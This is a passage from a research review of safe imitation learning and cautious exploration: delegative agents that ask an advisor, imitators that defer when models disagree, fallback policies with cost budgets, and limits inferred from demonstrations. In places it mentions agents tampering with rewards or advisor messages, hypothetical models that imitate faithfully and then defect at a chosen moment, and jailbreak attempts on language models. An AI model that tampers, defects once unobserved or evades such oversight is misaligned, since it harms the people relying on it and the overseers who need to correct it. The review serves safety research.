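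The agent discards unlikely hypotheses so that it doesn't delegate forever over remote possibilities, but it may discard the true one. The chance of this is at most η(N − 1), or 1% with eleven hypotheses and η at 0.001. If it happens, nothing prevents the agent from taking an action the advisor would never take.

The assumption about the advisor is the hardest to satisfy. If the advisor ever tosses the cup, the agent learns that tossing is safe. In a 2021 forum discussion, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a participant asked about a trap that the demonstrator enters once in a billion times. Kosoy confirmed that the theorem then places no limit on the agent's chance of entering it, but said that the result extends easily to advisors who make fatal mistakes much less often than they take optimal actions.

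Kosoy called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" in the first version of the theory, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). The requirement also excludes one of the main uses Kosoy had in mind, preventing catastrophes that people cannot prevent themselves. When MIRI announced the 2019 paper, it mentioned a variant that can handle some of these catastrophes. It also reported that, under certain assumptions, delegation stops the agent from tampering with its reward or with the advisor's messages, because a sane advisor would never do so.

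### An imitator that underestimates every action

Kosoy's method assumes a world with a finite number of states, but in driving on real roads, no situation ever recurs exactly. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) dropped both this assumption and the reward. Their agent only tries to act as the demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts.

Like any Bayesian imitator, the agent assigns probabilities to many models of the demonstrator and updates them whenever the demonstrator acts. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. If three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the agent removes the third when α is 0.1 but keeps it when α is 0.01. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

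The agent assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its kept models gives that action. For example, if a car meets an obstacle and the agent has kept three models of how the driver would respond, it assigns braking the lowest of the three probabilities that the models give for braking.

| | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
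| Model C | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Lowest | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 |

The lowest values add up to 0.85. The agent therefore brakes 80% of the time, continues 5% of the time and asks the driver what to do the remaining 15% of the time. It never swerves by itself, because one plausible model gives swerving a probability of zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that considered the models equally likely would average them and swerve 6.7% of the time.

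If the driver swerves when asked, this rules out model C. The agent would then ask 10% of the time in the same situation, and would sometimes swerve without asking.

Unlike a KL penalty, this approach responds to unfamiliar states. Recordings of a nurse handing cups to adults fit many models of the nurse, and those models predict different actions when a toddler is in the chair. If the agent keeps several of those models, it asks a person what to do because their predictions differ.

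Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the employee chooses each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, which included about 12,300 requests, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

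### What the imitator's theorems guarantee

The proofs assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list, with some starting probability w. The chance that the agent ever drops this model is then at most α/w. If all the models start equally likely, the researchers' α of 10⁻¹⁴ makes that chance less than one in 180 million.

While the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. The agent is therefore never more likely to take an action without asking than the demonstrator would be to take it. Requests for help raise the total slightly, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked. If model A is the true driver, the car continues by itself 5% of the time and asks 15% of the time. The driver chooses to continue in 5% of those requests, which brings the total to 5.75%.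 In general, if the agent asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control. Over an episode in which the asking probabilities add up to 2, no sequence of actions becomes more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

An agent that always asked would pass these tests, so the researchers also limited how often it asks. They proved that the expected sum of θ³ over the agent's entire life is at most

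|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

If the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, asking becomes rare but may never stop. For example, the sum would be finite if the probability of asking at step n were 1/√n, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million.

The bound is extremely loose. For the travel agency it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although a sum of cubed probabilities over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The small α that makes the true model safe also makes the bound this large. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the bound that the agent asks rarely, but it tested only a very simple demonstrator.

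The paper's main theorem is that events which are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, provided the world responds the same way whoever chooses the action. The theorem's numerical bound contains the same enormous factor, so in practice it rules out little except events that the demonstrator would never cause. Those events also have zero probability under the imitator, as long as the imitator keeps the true model.

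### Holding a reward-seeking agent near the cautious imitator

An imitator does not try to do better than its demonstrator, so Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the base policy for an agent that does seek reward. Any limit on the agent's KL divergence from the cautious imitator also applies to its KL divergence from the demonstrator, which is not true with an ordinary imitator.

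The result holds because the demonstrator gives every action at least as high a probability as the imitator does, and raising the base policy's probabilities can only lower the KL divergence. In the example where the trusted policy always chooses tails, a cautious imitator that kept the true model would give heads zero probability, so the agent could never choose heads.

This base policy can also be too strict. Because model C gives swerving zero probability, an agent under any finite KL limit could never swerve at the obstacle, even if the real driver sometimes does. The imitator's probabilities for the three actions add up to only 0.85, so an agent that always acts there diverges from it by at least ln(1/0.85), or 0.16 nats. A total KL limit of 10 nats would allow at most 61 such decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and recommend that it then ask a person.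 They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a related agent that seeks reward while assuming that the worst plausible model of the world is true. The agent provably does at least about as well as its mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. The paper gives only informal arguments that the agent would do significantly better than some mentors.

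### When the advisor does not know enough

A person can give useful demonstrations without being able to recognise every danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe that a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar. The mentor might not see the danger if an agent proposed that sequence. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask what the mentor would do than to ask the mentor to approve an action it proposes.

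Asking the advisor stops being safer when the agent has already created a situation that the advisor doesn't understand. One critic of delegative learning imagined an agent partway through building a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who doesn't know how reactors work. An advisor who behaves sensibly in ordinary life might not make a sensible choice at that point.

One suggested remedy is for the advisor to keep a diary of the reasons for each action, which the agent learns to continue. A careful advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an agent that learned from this advisor would write such an explanation before building one. The critic replied that this amounts to requiring the agent to be transparent. The suggestion's defender agreed in part, but argued that delegation would produce the transparency without a separate technique. Nobody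 offered a proof, and a false explanation could still persuade an advisor.

The advisor's false beliefs are another problem. In the essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considers a setting where only the advisor knows the reward, and the advisor is uncertain about the world. Kosoy proves that if the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent's behaviour approaches what is best according to those beliefs. An advisor who wrongly thinks a cleaning fluid is harmless can therefore pass this mistake on to the agent.

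Kosoy argues that this is about the best anyone can expect. If an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which world it is in, it needs somebody's prior knowledge to decide whether to take the action.

The advisor in that essay may also enter a trap occasionally. A reader asked how the agent could then be safe, and Kosoy replied that the theory assumes advisors who become more careful as the horizon lengthens. In a three-action example, the advisor's chance of choosing the trap must fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)) as the horizon t grows. At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, that expression is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, an error rate no human advisor achieves.

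Asking also takes time. A driver who isn't watching the road can't choose between braking and swerving in half a second, so the car needs something safe to do while it waits. A participant in the 2021 discussion raised a larger version of this problem, in which many cautious systems all stop to ask at once.

### The number of questions and the cost of computing them

The most detailed objection in that discussion concerned models that imitate the demonstrator perfectly until a particular moment and then do something harmful. If there are a million such models, each with a different moment, and all are about as probable as the true one, the agent has to ask a million times to eliminate them. More generally, the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, and the critic thought that w for a realistic model of a person might be less than 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴.

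Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly rule out most wrong models. Recorded demonstrations help in the same way. If half the models are confidently wrong about a recorded action, that action nearly doubles the probability of the true model. This leaves the harmful models that have made no mistakes so far, so the number of questions the agent asks depends on how probable those models are compared with the true one.

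Another participant sketched an algorithm for yes-or-no decisions that makes this precise. Let m be an upper limit on the combined starting probability of the harmful models, and d a lower limit on the starting probability of the true model. The agent answers by itself when the models in favour of one answer outweigh the others by more than m, or when all the remaining models agree. It needs to ask a person roughly log(1/m) + m/d questions. If m is one in a million and d is one in a billion, that is on the order of 1,000 questions, compared with a billion under the simpler estimate of 1/d.

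The critic accepted the calculation for demonstrators who always make the same choice in the same situation, but doubted that m/d is small. If it takes 100 more bits to describe the true model than a harmful one, m/d is about 10³⁰. Neither the critic nor Cohen had a proof, but Cohen guessed that the true model would be simpler, because a harmful model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it.

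The imitator's choices are also hard to compute. If the models are programs with a strict time limit, a computer could in principle run the method, but it would have to track an enormous number of models. Neural network training usually produces only one, so participants suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help whenever they disagree. Others objected that such networks tend to make the same mistakes. If five networks trained on the same summer driving all give swerving on snow a 30% chance, the lowest value is 30%, and the car swerves without asking even if the driver never would. Cohen agreed and said the solution was meant only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

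Robotics researchers had already built simpler systems that ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a driving agent by Zhang and Cho (2017) that hands over control when a second model predicts the agent's error will be too large. Menda and colleagues (2019) used disagreement among several networks as one of their triggers, which made their imitator more robust. Hoque and colleagues (2021) added a second, lower threshold for handing control back, so the person faces fewer but longer interruptions. All of these experiments used environments that restart, so they do not test how well asking for help prevents irreversible mistakes.

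The October 2024 paper on the silent teacher described a practical approximation of the cautious imitator as still an open question, and said that no leading language model had been trained this way. It suggested that groups of networks might be a step towards such an approximation, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, it did not endorse using a group without a strong argument that the group covers all the important ways in which the demonstrator might behave.

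## Leaving the demonstrations safely: fallback policies and inferred limits

A self-driving car often can't wait for a person to answer a question, but it can hand control to a cautious program that is always ready. This program doesn't have to drive like a person, and having it as a fallback lets the learning agent safely try things that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers have also used demonstrations to infer the limits people keep to, so that an agent can safely do new things within those limits.

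### A budget for harm

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy and learns to improve on it. The cautious policy also serves as the fallback. It can come from recorded data or from training in a simulator, so it doesn't have to imitate a person.

The agent receives a reward, such as progress towards a goal, and a separate *cost* that measures harm, such as the violence of a collision. Engineers set a budget d, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within it. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and the fallback controls every later step. If the sum is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

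Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has spent 6, and later costs count as much as earlier ones. The robot can take an action with an estimated cost of 3, because the total would be 9. An action with an estimated cost of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the fallback takes over. The robot still has enough budget to retreat because the check on its previous action included the expected cost of retreating.

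The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The agent learns a model of its environment from experience, and the model gives an uncertainty σ for each prediction. The estimated cost of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ · ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ · σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where c is the cost of a step, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The fallback chooses every action after the first. Two actions with the same predicted cost of 2 might therefore have estimates of 3 and 5, because the model has more data about one of them.

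As the agent gathers data, its model becomes less uncertain, and the algorithm permits actions that it would have blocked earlier. Wendl and colleagues speed this up by giving the agent a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. SOOPER therefore sends the agent to unfamiliar states whenever it can still retreat within the safety limit, whereas a penalty on those states would keep it away.

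The agent plans these trips inside its learned model, where it can try dangerous actions harmlessly. A simulated episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more by itself. Without this feature, the agent's costs stayed high in both tasks tested.

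### What the safety theorem needs

Theorem 1 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Because the guarantee covers an average, a budget of 10 allows a crash in one episode out of ten if a crash costs 100 and nothing else costs anything. Discounting loosens the limit further for late crashes. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts for only about 5% of its full cost. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work, and they also leave open how to protect an agent that never gets to start a new episode.

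The theorem requires a fallback that keeps within the budget from the start of an episode, under every model of the world that the agent initially considers plausible. A fallback cloned from careless drivers may exceed the budget by itself, and handing control to it then offers no protection. It is less of a problem if the fallback copes badly only with some later situations, because the estimate includes the cost of that behaviour and the agent turns back before reaching them. However, the agent may then never find the best route, if that route passes through states from which the fallback retreats badly.

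The theorem also assumes that the environment is smooth, meaning that small changes in state or action have small effects, and that engineers know a limit on how abrupt those effects can be. This lets the agent infer what is true of states it has not visited from nearby states that it has. Without smoothness, these inferences can be wrong. For example, a wheeled robot that has only driven on level floors may judge the next ten centimetres safe when they are the top of a staircase.

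The model's uncertainty must be calibrated, meaning that the true values lie within its stated margins. If the model were overconfident away from its data, like the clones that Rudner and colleagues studied, the estimated cost would be too low in unfamiliar places, and the agent would go ahead when it should retreat. Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks and use their disagreement as σ. They found this reliable in their experiments, although such networks can all make the same mistake.

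Calibration also isn't enough if the fallback policy can't handle the situation that triggered it. When a toddler climbs into the chair during a handover, a well-calibrated model becomes uncertain and the cautious fallback policy takes over, but that policy must still be able to act safely around the toddler.

Finally, the algorithm needs a cost it can measure. If the cost counts collisions but not spilled tea, the agent can spill tea without using its budget. Wendl and colleagues observe that keeping cost separate from reward stops an agent from trading harm for reward. This holds only for harm that engineers include in the cost, and a cost, like a reward, can be a flawed proxy. Wendl and colleagues also extend the theorem to costs the agent has to learn, by adding a margin for its uncertainty about them. That version also requires calibrated predictions of the cost.

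Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem calls for a great deal of caution. It sets

λ = C · [γ / (1 − γ)] · (1 + √m) · β / σ_noise,

where C is at least as large as the highest possible cost of a step, m is the number of values that describe the state, β is the width of the confidence margins and σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at a single step then adds almost 6 to the estimated cost. An agent with a budget of 10 would hand over control almost immediately until its model was extremely accurate.

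### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including making robots walk and driving a small vehicle to a goal without disturbing fragile vases. They trained each cautious policy in a version of the simulator with different physics, then let the agent learn in the correct one. The average cost never exceeded the budget in any task. In each task, SOOPER earned at least as much reward as every rival method that kept within the budget.

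A vehicle could still have collisions with zero violations of the budget. The researchers averaged costs over batches of 128 episodes. In the vehicle tasks, the cost was 1 for each step on which the vehicle hit a vase, set one moving too fast or entered a hazard zone, so the budget allowed a few such steps.

They also trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy. The cautious policy came from a simulator of the car's physics. In five training runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice that policy's reward, again without exceeding the budget. It also stayed within the budget when the researchers built the cautious policy from 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving.

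In further simulations, random disturbances shifted each control by up to an eighth of its range. The theorem assumes a different kind of disturbance, but the agent still kept within its budget.

The cautious policy kept the agent safe and also helped it explore. In one test, the researchers halved the goal's size to make it harder to find. An agent that started from the cautious policy but could fall back only on braking stayed safe and learned more slowly. Agents that learned from scratch did not master the task in 200 episodes, including one that had the cautious policy as its fallback. As in *Behavioral Exploration*, existing behaviour was a useful guide to what to try, but here the agent could go beyond it.

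### Simpler fallbacks

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes an earlier fallback method in which a teacher took over whenever the agent reached an unfamiliar state. The method did not need to estimate costs. The teachers were automatic controllers that did their tasks safely but not very well.

The agent keeps a memory of states and the action to take in each. A new state counts as known if its distance from a state in memory is no more than the average distance the teacher moves in one step. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus random noise. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known one. The agent updates its memory only after episodes whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far.

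In a simulated parking task, the teacher took the long way round an obstacle. The agent eventually found a shorter route on the other side, which the teacher had never shown, and dropped the old route from its memory. With little or no noise, the car never hit anything, but at best it parked only slightly better than the teacher. At the noise level that earned the highest total reward, the car collided an average of 78.8 times in 500 trials.

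In a helicopter simulator, the agent could also improve without crashing if the noise was moderate. Larger amounts of noise more than halved the total penalty for drifting off position but caused some crashes. The winner of a 2009 competition on the same task did slightly better but crashed far more during training.

Familiarity is only a rough guide to danger. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering and switched off exploration, the car collided repeatedly because the stored actions were safe only with the original amount of error. SOOPER instead adds unfamiliarity to the estimated cost, so an agent can enter an unfamiliar state if its budget allows and must leave a familiar one if the estimated cost is too high.

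In both of these methods, the learning agent does the exploring and a cautious policy takes over. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a fallback to a policy cloned from demonstrations. The cloned policy generates a series of movements for a robot arm, and the program calculates all the space the arm would sweep through. The arm carries out the first part of the plan only if that space is clear and a separate planner can find a safe way to stop afterwards. If either check fails, the arm follows the stopping plan it already has.

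The clones collided in 5–35% of attempts without this filter and in none with it. Some of the most successful clones did much worse once the filter was on, because they had often completed their tasks by breaking the safety limits. Imitating successful demonstrations had not made them safe. In other cases, the filter led a clone to complete the task in a new way, and its success rate rose. The guarantee requires accurate information about the robot and the objects around it, which Jung and colleagues assume is available.

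### Limits inferred from safe demonstrations

SOOPER and RAIL both depend on engineers to define harm. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoCoRL, which infers limits from demonstrations known to be safe. The demonstrators can have different, unknown goals. The method assumes only that they all keep to the same limits.

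The method describes each policy by its *feature expectations*, which are the average totals of certain measurements over an episode. For a driver, these might be the seconds spent speeding and the seconds spent too close to another car. In symbols, with discounting,

f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · f(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Lindner and colleagues assume that each hidden cost is a weighted sum of the features. A policy's total cost is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations.

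Suppose three safe drivers have the totals below. Each driver's two totals must not add up to more than 10, but the learner doesn't know this rule.

| Policy | Seconds speeding | Seconds too close | Hidden cost | Does CoCoRL allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Driver B | 8 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Driver C | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| New policy P | 5 | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| New policy Q | 8 | 6 | 14 | No |
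| New policy R | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If each driver is a point on a graph, CoCoRL allows every policy whose point is in the triangle they form, including its edges. This triangle is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations. Policy P is halfway between A and B, so its hidden cost is halfway between 8 and 10, and the same holds for any other linear cost. A weighted average of numbers within a limit is also within it, so every policy in the hull is safe whatever the true weights are.

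Policy R is harmless, but CoCoRL excludes it because nothing in the data shows that speeding is bad, and the same data would also fit a rule against driving too slowly. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest region a learner can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions.

This restriction is stricter than the coverage measure in *Behavioral Exploration*, which would not exclude Q. But CoCoRL does not require a policy within the permitted totals to behave like the drivers. Policy P might do all its speeding in one burst, or weave from side to side in a way no demonstrator did. If weaving is dangerous and no feature measures it, the assumption about costs is false and the guarantee fails.

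The guarantee also applies to exact averages, which nobody can observe. To keep the error in every cost below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, Lindner and colleagues require more than

d · ln(nk/δ) / [ 2ε² · (1 − γ) ]

recordings from each demonstrator, where d is now the number of features, n the number of limits and k the number of demonstrators. With two features, two limits, 100 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 8,300 recordings each. With these settings, no total cost can exceed 10, so the permitted error is 1% of the maximum.

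### Driving straight after seeing only turns

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a simulated four-way junction. The demonstrations came from computer-generated drivers who had different goals and preferences but all kept to the same limits on factors such as speed and distance from other cars. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the researchers then rewarded a new agent for going straight on.

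The agent learned to cross the junction safely. The comparison method, an idealised imitator, did much worse because it could choose only among the demonstrated policies, none of which went straight on. Limits on speed and distance still make sense when the route changes, unlike a recorded turn of the steering wheel. The choice of features matters here too. If a feature counted time spent going straight, it would be zero in every demonstration, and CoCoRL would forbid going straight under the strict hull rule.

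The optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy inside the hull, especially with few demonstrations. The agent then used a default controller that stopped before the junction and stayed there. This kept the agent within its limits but earned no reward. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies that performed well.

CoCoRL also stayed safe when the surrounding traffic changed from defensive to aggressive drivers. The imitator became unsafe, because actions that were safe among defensive drivers could break the limits among aggressive ones. CoCoRL keeps the inferred limits and computes a new policy for the new traffic.

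The researchers also tried *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. The resulting agents usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

Lindner and colleagues prove that this approach can fail even with perfect demonstrations. Suppose a shortcut saves time but disturbs the neighbours, so drivers are allowed to take it on at most half their trips. The best driver who respects the limit takes it on exactly half. An ordinary reward can make this the best behaviour only if both routes earn the same, but then an agent can break the limit by taking the shortcut on every trip and still earn just as much.

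### What the inferred limit describes

Other methods infer limits from demonstrators whose goals are known. If an expert passes up a chance to earn more reward, a rule probably forbade it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that a learner reasoning this way tends to treat everything the expert did not do as forbidden. If an expert always walks round the left side of a kitchen table, the learner may conclude that the right side is forbidden. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks. Once another task takes the expert round the right side, the learner drops the mistaken rule but keeps real ones, such as not breaking plates.

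An inferred limit may also depend on the demonstrator's equipment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that such methods learn the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, called a backward reachable tube, and not just the failures themselves. For example, a careful driver avoids hitting a tree, and also avoids being two metres from it at high speed. The size of this set depends on the car's brakes, so a limit learned from cars with good brakes would be too loose for a heavy lorry.

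### When some demonstrators are unsafe

CoCoRL's guarantee requires every demonstrator to be safe. Suppose a fourth driver, D, speeds for 12 seconds and is too close to other cars for 10, with a hidden cost of 22. The hull now includes D's policy and a policy halfway between B and D, which has a cost of 16. Both exceed the limit of 10.

Careful driving by the other 199 drivers doesn't help. A clone of all 200 would drive like D on about one trip in 200, but CoCoRL treats D's point as just as safe as the others. If speeding saves time, an agent rewarded for arriving early may settle on D's behaviour for every trip. The method's practical version could make this worse. To simplify the calculation, it builds the hull by repeatedly adding the demonstration furthest from those already included, so it is likely to add an extreme driver early.

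Lindner and colleagues name unsafe demonstrations as a main limitation. Later methods handle them by using examples labelled as unsafe. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a large collection of successful demonstrations of varying safety and a small collection of successful but clearly unsafe ones. For driving, the small collection might contain demonstrations of people running red lights.

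The method trains a network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1. If C(U) is the total cost of an unsafe recording and C(M) that of one from the mixed collection, training raises

exp(C(U)) / [ exp(C(U)) + exp(C(M)) ].

With totals of 3 and 1, this is 0.88, and it approaches 1 as the gap between the totals widens. Some recordings in the mixed collection are just as unsafe as the labelled ones, so the comparison is sometimes wrong. Burnwal and colleagues found that this did not harm their results, probably because the mixed recordings are safer on average. The agent then clones the mixed collection while keeping its estimated total cost below a limit. On simulated speed-limit and navigation tasks, the researchers report that it outperformed the best rival on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 while earning high rewards.

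*SafeMIL* (2025) addresses a similar problem, using a few recordings of unwanted behaviour and many unlabelled recordings that mix good and bad behaviour. Both methods need far fewer labels than checking every demonstrator would. But they learn a cost from examples, so they cannot offer CoCoRL's guarantee. An agent that clones the mixed collection also has less freedom to do something new.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, adapted the geometric idea behind CoCoRL to language models. They trained a set of flat boundaries to separate texts labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. They did this instead of building a hull around safe examples, partly because a hull is impossible to compute with the thousands of features inside a language model. When the model's internal state crosses a boundary, the program looks for the smallest change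 that brings it back and makes that change before the model picks the next word.

This reduced the success of attempts to trick three small models into giving harmful answers, with little effect on their general knowledge. However, the boundaries classified only 84–91% of test examples correctly. Unlike in CoCoRL, an unsafe example does not automatically enlarge the safe region, but the region is only as reliable as the labels and the trained boundaries.
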